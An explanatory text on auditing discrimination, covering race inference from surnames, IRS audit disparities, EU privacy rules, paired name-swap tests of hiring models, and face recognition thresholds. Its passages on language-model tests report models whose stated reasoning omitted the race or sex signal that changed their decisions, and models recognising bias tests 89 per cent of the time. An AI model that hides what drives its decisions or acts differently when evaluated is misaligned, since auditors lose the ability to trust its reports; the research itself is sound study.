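When people's race is not recorded, US auditors often estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method uses census data on how common each surname is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of each neighbourhood. It combines them to calculate the probability that a person belongs to a given group.

Suppose 12 per cent of the population is Black, so the odds that an applicant is Black start at 12:88. The applicant has a surname shared by 5 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 others. Because the name is five times as common among Black people, the odds rise to 60:88, a probability of 41 per cent. The applicant also lives in a neighbourhood where 4 in every 100,000 Black people and 2 in every 100,000 others live. That doubles the odds to 120:88, a probability of 58 per cent.

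Bayes' rule does the same calculation in one step. With $B$ for Black, $N$ for not Black, $S$ for the surname and $G$ for the neighbourhood:

$$P(B \mid S,G) = \frac{P(S \mid B)\,P(G \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(S \mid B)\,P(G \mid B)\,P(B) + P(S \mid N)\,P(G \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This is probably not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

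The method works for race because American surnames and neighbourhoods differ so much by race. An auditor can often guess someone's sex from their first name, and their age from the year they left school, but can infer almost nothing about disability from a name and address.

Even accurate probabilities of group membership do not determine the size of a disparity. Suppose a neighbourhood has 60 loan applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and the lender approves 50 of the 100. All 50 could belong to A, or 10 could belong to A and 40 to B. Kallus and colleagues proved that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, an auditor cannot calculate the exact disparity from one dataset with decisions but no race and another with race but no decisions. They showed how to calculate the narrowest range of disparities consistent with both datasets. The range is narrower when information such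 as neighbourhood predicts race more accurately, as it would if 99 of the 100 applicants belonged to A.

### Why the estimates can err in opposite directions

Auditors commonly use one of two methods to turn these probabilities into a single estimate. They can assign people to a group whenever the probability passes a threshold, such as 50 or 80 per cent, and leave out everyone else. Or they can weight each person by these probabilities, counting someone with a 58 per cent probability of being Black as 0.58 of a Black applicant and 0.42 of a non-Black applicant.

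*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor using a 50 per cent threshold would assign everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, and report a gap of 100 points. Weighting each person by the probability of group membership gives the correct gap of 40 points.

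Weighting is correct here only because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose instead that the lender approves 63 of the 70 people from A and 18 of the 30 from B in the rich neighbourhood, and 12 of the 30 from A and 7 of the 70 from B in the poor one. The true gap is now 50 points. Weighting spreads each neighbourhood's approvals over both groups in proportion to their numbers, which hides the lender's preference for A over B among neighbours.

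| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours A among neighbours | 50 points | 62 points | 25 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The last row uses another example from Chen and colleagues. Group B does better than group A within each neighbourhood but worse overall, because more of B's members live in the poor neighbourhood. Both estimates are too high in this case, so an auditor cannot assume that weighting is always the cautious choice.

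The team also tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. When the team inferred race from neighbourhood alone, thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Stricter thresholds made the overstatement worse. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 per cent, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who remained lived in the most segregated areas, where approval rates were lower.

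The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Critics argued that the method exaggerates disparities. The mortgage results support their general point about thresholds, but do not show how large the true disparity at Ally was.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The IRS uses software to help choose which tax returns to audit, and race is not among the inputs. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the agency nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

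The researchers used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and a neighbourhood of 600 to 3,000 people, then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The weighted estimate put the audit rate at 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. For the second estimate, they fitted a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black and compared its values at probabilities of 0 and 1, which gave a gap of 1.34 percentage points.

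The true gap lies between these estimates if two conditions hold. The weighted estimate is too low if, among taxpayers with the same inferred probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The straight-line estimate is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher inferred probability more often, perhaps because they tend to have lower incomes.

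To check the conditions, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where many voters state their race. Both conditions held, and matches with voter records from six other states gave similar results. The national estimate still depends on taxpayers elsewhere resembling those the team matched. But without the two conditions, the worst-case bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not even show which group the IRS audited more often.

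Most of the gap in audit rates came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment that tops up low and middle earnings. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to face an audit. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the team's main breakdown.

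Finding the cause of the disparity was harder, because the IRS learns how much tax people owe only if it audits them. Employers similarly don't learn how well the applicants they reject would have done the job. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns for research. Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 of these audits to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the overall audit rate the same.

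| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax, from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax, from any source | 0.74% | 1.63% |

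The disparity reverses when the software is set to detect all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits. Large overclaims often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and these errors were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest sums of unpaid tax usually come from hidden business income, and the people who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. The disparity therefore resulted mainly from a policy decision about which errors to pursue.

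Prediction errors probably added to the racial gap. Choosing returns by predicted overclaims produces a larger gap than choosing them by actual overclaims, as the table shows. One possible reason is that the IRS checks claims for children against birth records, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

The evidence for what causes the gap is less direct than the evidence for the gap itself, because the IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential and the researchers had to build their own version. But their version produced a similar disparity from much the same data, and public documents confirm that the main EITC audit programme looks for people who do not qualify for credits.

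Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants with its current staff.

### Privacy and the law

A file that lists applicants' race or disabilities could leak, or a recruiter could use it to discriminate. Auditors can infer race instead of asking, but this labels people without their consent and is often wrong about individuals. But the IRS case shows that a system can produce a large racial disparity without using race. Measuring that disparity requires some information about race.

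A voluntary survey can keep the answers from whoever makes the decision. US lenders may collect otherwise forbidden details for a self-test of their own compliance, and the law firm Morgan Lewis's *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) advises employers to keep inviting employees to state their race and sex. Many people will not answer, but a careful follow-up of a random sample of those who refuse could reveal roughly how many belong to each group. In the earlier example, that information narrowed the range from 0.32–2.2 to 0.58–1.7.

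A trusted third party can also hold the sensitive data, match it to the decisions and release only totals. The tax study did this in part: Treasury economists handled the steps that required names, and matched taxpayers to voter records in an environment isolated from the main analysis. The third party must still suppress very small groups, because a table showing that an employer rejected its only Black applicant reveals what happened to that person.

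European law gives special protection to data on race, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other characteristics, but not sex or age. These rules may still apply when auditors infer race from names, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information indirectly revealing a specially protected characteristic can count as sensitive data.

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, roughly the vendors, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

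The broader permission still covers only strictly necessary processing. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had urged legislators to set this limit, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement restored it. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who returns a year later may therefore be unable to repeat the test.

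Article 4a also forbids the organisation to transfer the sensitive data to other parties or let them see it. Read literally, this rules out giving an outside auditor a file of applicants' race, and seems to rule out a trusted third party as well. The ban also makes it harder for an employer that knows applicants' race to work with a vendor that holds their scores. The simplest solution is probably for the vendor to send the scores to the employer, which can then calculate the disparities and publish the totals. But the new permission does not require deployers to test for bias, so an employer can still avoid learning about disparities by not collecting the data.

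## Paired tests that change only a sign of group membership

In a paired test, an auditor submits two invented applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the outcomes. This avoids two problems with records of real decisions, which often don't show which group people belong to or whether the groups were equally qualified. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers, who are harder to test than software because they would notice two identical CVs.

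### Field experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They chose first names that were much more common in one racial group in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as Black. For most advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly gave one CV in each pair a Black name and the other a white name. The four CVs were different, but each was as likely to have a Black name as a white one, so differences between the CVs averaged out.

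Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger CV raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but by only 0.5 points for Black names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, with up to four pairs of applications per job. This is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics records. Employers contacted about 25 per cent of applicants with white names and 23 per cent of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other features of the applications. The impact ratio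 is about 0.92, so the gap passes the four-fifths rule, although it is far too large to be due to chance.

The team sent enough applications to each company to compare employers as well. It identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent. Those companies accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so pooling the results again hid disparities. Both experiments stopped at the employer's first contact, so neither measured who got the job.

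### Building a paired test for software

An auditor can give software the same CV under two names, so that nothing else differs between the two versions. The auditor must first choose which signal of group membership to use. A name appears on almost every CV, but a reader or a model may not associate it with the intended group. A club, a pronoun or a dialect can be a clearer signal but may also convey other things. Membership of a society for Black engineers, for instance, also suggests a keen interest in engineering. Kline and colleagues listed an LGBTQ school club on some CVs and an academic or political club on others, which let them separate the effect of that club from the effect of listing any club. Auditors also need many names, so that one unusual name does not skew the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), whose test is set in Japan, uses twelve male and twelve female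 names for every CV.

Next, the auditor builds the matched inputs. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe one way to do this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). They have a language model write CVs without a name, age or other personal details, then produce versions that add them. They include CVs that clearly do not suit the job as well as ones that do, because a system can also discriminate by promoting weak candidates from a favoured group.

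A language model that rewrites a CV may change the qualifications by accident. Yashwant and colleagues propose checking for this by measuring whether the added details change the ranking system's score. But bias in the ranking system would change the score too, so a changed score could have either cause. Comparing the texts is safer. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, using a program that rejected any difference between versions of a CV except the words they had inserted on purpose.

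Changing several signals at once makes the result hard to interpret. One example from Yashwant and colleagues replaces a young man who lives nearby with a young woman who lives very far away, speaks Arabic and has a disability. If she scored lower, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

The auditor then assigns names to CVs, and CVs to places in a list, at random or in a balanced rotation. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that language models ranking four candidates moved the first one listed up by 0.11 places on average. If white names always came first, this position effect would look like racial bias. In one of their follow-up tests, a gap of 0.32 against Black names appeared only because those names were on weaker applications. The gap shrank to almost nothing when they compared applications of similar strength.

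Finally, the auditor submits the versions and compares the scores, ranks or decisions. To compare ranks, the auditor should change one candidate's name and keep the other candidates the same. Yashwant and colleagues instead rank the neutral CVs against one another, then do the same for all the CVs with a given set of personal details. If the system took five points off every woman's score, the women's order would stay the same, so this rank comparison would miss the penalty, although their separate comparison of scores would catch it.

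### Score differences and flipped decisions

Suppose an auditor submits four CVs for the sales manager's job, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the system passes anyone who scores at least 70.

| CV | Score with man's name | Score with woman's name | Difference | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 86 | 4 | Both |
| 2 | 71 | 69 | 2 | Man only |
| 3 | 68 | 72 | −4 | Woman only |
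| 4 | 50 | 46 | 4 | Neither |

The average score difference is 1.5 points in men's favour. Changing the name flips the decision for two of the four CVs, or 50 per cent. But one flip favours the man and the other favours the woman, so men and women pass at the same rate.

With $n$ pairs, let $s_i^M$ and $s_i^W$ be the scores of CV $i$ with a man's and a woman's name. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the man passes and $c$ the number in which only the woman does. Then

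$$\text{average difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^M - s_i^W\right) \qquad \text{flip share} = \frac{b+c}{n} \qquad \text{gap in pass rates} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

A two-point difference flipped the decision on the second CV because its score was near the threshold. The first CV's score was further away, so even a four-point difference didn't change the decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies the same two calculations, the score shift and the flip, to individual applicants to select decisions for human review.

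McNemar's test checks whether the gap in pass rates could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs with different outcomes:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of candidates. The model passed only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The flip share was therefore 5.8 per cent, and the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-named candidates. The test statistic was about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

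Changing a candidate's name can flip many decisions even when average scores barely differ between groups. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of invented CVs, changing only the name. Two models then scored some of the candidates out of 10. When these models were given only the sentence in each summary about the candidate's fit for the job, average scores for the eight combinations of race and sex were almost equal. Yet with a pass mark of 6, changing the name flipped about 9 per cent of decisions by one model and 10 per cent by the other.

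The name may not have caused all of those flips, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Nghiem and colleagues looked at cases where a new name had changed a summary's wording unusually sharply. In 72 to 88 per cent of them, running the same name again also produced an unusually large change. An auditor should therefore submit some identical inputs twice and report the share of answers that flip alongside the share that flip when the name changes.

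### What recent tests of language models found

Gao and colleagues ran their test on 13 other models, all released in 2024 or later, using real US job advertisements. None of these models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, although two of those results would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favoured white people or men.

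| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5's racial gap is about the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed since 2023, but they tested only one model from that year.

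*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in the same direction. The researchers used real CVs to test GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With short prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added a description of a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which changing the signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

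Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. To check whether their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 places, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. The test used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so the result may not hold for other profiles.

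Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to suggest salaries. Every model suggested higher average salaries for the men's versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive", while the women's contained words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the team combined each kind of name with each kind of wording. The table shows how much each change raised the suggested salary when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

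| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Stereotypically male wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The name, title and pronouns raised salaries in three of the four models, but much of the original gap came from the adjectives. When the researchers told the models to act as a senior expert with fairness training, the name still had a detectable effect only on Llama. A preference for "decisive" over "empathetic" applies to anyone who uses those words. It would disadvantage women as a group only if they describe themselves as "empathetic" more often than men do, and that would be a question of disparate impact.

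### Why the results disagree

Studies from 2024 had already reported bias in both directions. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 mini suggests that differences between models explain some of the disagreement, but Karvonen and Marks got small and large gaps from the same models by changing the prompt. Adding information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in the three commercial models. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gaps, and telling them to be highly selective brought the gaps back. Deleting the references to diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

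Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and switched off reasoning where they could. Their result is good evidence about that setting, but the same models might behave differently with an employer's full instructions.

The kind of answer researchers ask for also matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed women more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues, while a DeepSeek model suggested higher pay for men in the test by Keita and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions, but a single model could also favour women for interviews and suggest lower salaries for them, in which case an audit of only one decision would miss the bias in the other.

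Ranking candidates side by side might reveal bias that rating them one at a time does not. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models gave minority applicants higher ratings but ranked some of them lower. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after correction, and the two groups had almost the same average rank.

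The researchers had to disguise the purpose of the ranking test. When they submitted four copies of one application under different names and allowed ties, the models always returned a tie. The models also returned a tie when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie is not evidence that a model treats races equally. When asked what such a request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore put the names on applications of varying quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and position. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time.

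### What a name signals besides race

A distinctively Black name may also suggest a poorer family, and an old-fashioned name may suggest an older applicant. Kline and colleagues limited the age problem by choosing Black and white names that were common among people born in the same years and assigning dates of birth at random.

Class is harder to separate from race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find the average education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between that average and the callback rate. If employers were using names to guess at class, an address in a wealthier area might have helped applicants with Black names more than those with white names, but it did not. Kline and colleagues compared contact rates for individual first names within each combination of race and sex, and found no significant differences.

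These checks make it unlikely that a few names with strong class associations produced the gap, but they cannot rule out that employers associated all the Black names with lower incomes. To separate the effects of race and class, an auditor could vary class independently, for example by giving applicants of both races hobbies that suggest wealth or poverty.

A test can also miss bias if the model does not pick up the signal of group membership. Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each application was meant to represent. The applications included clubs and languages as well as a name. The models were right at least 98.5 per cent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48 per cent for Native American versions and 8 per cent for white ones. In most failures, they answered that they could not tell. Vohra and Ravikiran did not make this check, so weak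 signals could explain part of their null result.

### Proxies that the test leaves unchanged

If the sales manager system deducts points for a career gap, it will do so whether the name is a man's or a woman's, so a paired test will miss the rule's effect on women. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* acknowledges that its method also misses any proxy the auditor has not listed.

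Removing names from a text does not remove every sign of group membership. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open models could infer applicants' identity from the wording of CVs without names, and other research in which models discriminated based on dialect alone.

An auditor can test the proxy itself. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black universities. A university also signals prestige and region, so the researchers used separate data to identify the patterns inside the open models that corresponded to race, then suppressed them. The gap shrank, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly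 to race.

Paired tests find only the proxies the auditor thinks to test. Selection rates in real records capture the combined effect of all proxies, but do not show which one is responsible for a disparity. Paired tests mainly provide evidence of disparate treatment and selection rates of disparate impact, and a system can pass one and fail the other.

### From a public model to an employer's product

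None of these tests of language models examined a hiring product as an employer had configured it. Yashwant and colleagues also demonstrated their method on a ranking model that they describe as representative of commercial systems. An employer's product adds its own prompt, filters and threshold, and Karvonen and Marks showed that changing the prompt alone can create a gap. A test of GPT-5.6 Terra therefore cannot establish whether a product built on it discriminates, whether or not the test finds a gap.

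The vendor or the employer can test the product directly by running the pairs through a test account with the employer's settings in place. Outsiders can send invented applications, as Kline and colleagues did, but they learn only whether the employer replied, not whether the software or a recruiter made the decision. Kline and colleagues compared the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites and found little difference between them, so screening software probably did not explain why some employers discriminated more than others. But they sent their last applications in 2021, before employers could have been using any of the language models tested here.

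## Why fixed weights make tests repeatable

The field experiments on employers had to be large because nobody can ask a recruiter the same question twice. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When they are fixed, nothing carries over from one test to the next, so an auditor can submit an application, change one detail, submit it again, and repeat this thousands of times.

### Why a model is easier to examine than a recruiter

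*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that repeatable tests should make discrimination easier to prove. Someone who sues over a recruiter's decision to reject them has to find out which rule the employer applied and why. Recruiters may lie about it, or may not know, because people make many judgements quickly and explain them afterwards. Statistics often can't reveal the rule either. If an employer made ten hires in five years and twenty qualifications might have mattered, there are too few similar applicants to compare.

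An auditor can check whether a model would have passed a particular applicant if one characteristic had been different. The auditor has to run the model to find out, because in general reading a program's code is not enough to know what it will do.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that produced the screener from past data. An auditor who has both can trace a disparity to the outcome the screener predicts, the information it receives about applicants, or the way the vendor trained it. In the sales manager example, the auditor could retrain the screener to predict revenue instead of review scores and see how much the gap between men and women shrinks. The auditor could also retrain it on the vendor's data and target. If the new version is much more accurate, the vendor either did poor work or tampered with the screener.

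The team demonstrated this kind of comparison with survey data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year US college. They built three models to predict college grades and used each to simulate admissions, always keeping the share of admitted students with low grades at 14 per cent. With a model that ignored race, 7 per cent of the admitted students were Black. The figure was 11 per cent when the team first adjusted the data to give both groups the same average school results, and 19 per cent when the model used race. US courts would probably not let a college use the last model, but experiments like this can show whether there is a less harmful alternative of the kind a Title VII plaintiff needs.

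Retraining is practical for a small model built from a few thousand employees' records but far too expensive for a large language model. An auditor of a product built on a large language model can therefore usually experiment only with the screener.

### What someone has to keep

Kleinberg and colleagues say these benefits depend on the training data, the objective and the models being stored and open to examination and experiment. They warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. In a later paper from the same team, Sunstein (2020) also says the benefits depend on changes to law and regulation.

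Kleinberg and colleagues' argument does not currently extend to systems that retrain constantly, such as web search and online advertising, where one screener replaces another so quickly that the company may not store any of them. Legislators could require such companies to store more. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this burden to that of the Dodd-Frank Act, which made US firms keep records of every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market.

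To reproduce a past decision, an auditor needs the exact input as well as the model. For example, if the software calculates an applicant's career gap from today's date and the auditor reruns the application a year later without setting the clock back, the gap will be a year longer and the score may fall. If the software ranks candidates against one another, the auditor needs every application on the original list.

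An auditor with the model and the inputs can replay past decisions, and a second auditor who repeats the work should get the same results. When a disparity shrinks over time, as it did in Barcelona, a software update and a change in who applies could both be causes. Replay can separate their effects. Suppose a vendor updates its model between 2025 and 2026, and an auditor runs both versions on both years' applicants. The table shows the impact ratio for women.

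| | 2025 applicants | 2026 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| New version | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The employer's records contain only the ratios for 2025 (0.70) and 2026 (0.78), so the improvement looks small. The replay shows that the update raised the ratio by about 0.15, while the change in applicants lowered it by about 0.08.

### The pymetrics replay

To study the blanket rejections in the pymetrics records, Bommasani and colleagues used replay to see how applicants would have fared in jobs they never applied for. They randomly chose 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on each person's stored gameplay. This was possible because 12 of the games were the same for every job, so a model built for one employer could score someone who had applied to another. The models were also deterministic, so the same gameplay always produced the same score. The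 company had changed its infrastructure over the years, and the researchers got results for only 939 of the applicants. The replay still produced about 465,000 outcomes, whereas in reality an average of only 1.23 models had assessed each person.

Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, or 11 per cent. But nobody applies for 495 jobs in different countries and occupations, so the team made a more realistic version in which applicants could apply only through models connected to those they had actually faced. Two models counted as connected if at least one real person had applied through both, which left an average of 145 models per applicant. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

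Applying widely helps, but less than it would if each application's outcome were independent of the others. The replay could not show whether the extra recommendations would have led to interviews, and it relied on pymetrics to run the models.

### Face recognition software on a common set of images

Government laboratories test face recognition software by running fixed versions of many products on the same images. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, reported results for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST found that most of the algorithms differed in accuracy between demographic groups.

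Police use "one-to-many" searches, which compare a photo of an unknown person with a whole database. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false matches were more common for Black women in a test on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Some algorithms did not have this problem, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. NIST still repeats its tests as developers submit new software. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings had changed by September 2026 but demographic disparities remained.

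The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the exact version of the facial recognition software that British police use to search their national database. The test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photos of 401 volunteers, taken in 2022, and about 180,000 police custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

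The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The table shows how often it found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned at least one wrong person when the person searched for was not in the database.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
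| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The same software can look fair or very unfair depending on the threshold. At 0.90 it returned no false matches, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the database, 91 per cent of the white people and only 87 per cent of the Black people. The disparity also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between the false match rates for Black and white people from about 5 to 39 percentage points, but reduces the ratio from well over 100 to about 4. The larger ratio is unstable because white people had almost no false matches at 0.80.

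Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The chiefs reversed the order the following month after police forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. That drop is much steeper than the laboratory's figures for correct matches would suggest. Some of the lost matches were presumably false, and security camera images are often worse than the volunteers' photos.

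The Home Office, which provides the system, would not tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a correct-match rate of over 99 per cent at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are large. The police database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test used, so false matches should be more common at any threshold.

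The National Physical Laboratory kept its images and video, so it could use them again on other products. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of software that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. The laboratory judged the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63 but not at 50. These thresholds are on a different scale from those in the table, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The verdict at 55 is weaker than it sounds because only three volunteers triggered false alerts, even with a watchlist of 180,000, and the laboratory counted a difference that was not statistically significant as equitable.

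### Why the same input can produce different outputs

Fixed weights guarantee the same result only if everything else that affects the output also stays the same. The pymetrics models came close to meeting this condition, but products built on language models often do not.

Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, a process called sampling. If a model gives an applicant a 60 per cent probability of "interview" and a 40 per cent probability of "reject", two runs of the same application will disagree 48 per cent of the time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. That makes the test repeatable but can distort the result. If a woman's name lowers the probability of an interview from 60 to 55 per cent, the decision at temperature zero does not change, whereas a drop from 51 to 49 per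 cent reverses it every time. An auditor should therefore measure disparities at the setting the employer uses, and use temperature zero mainly to check whether the system has changed.

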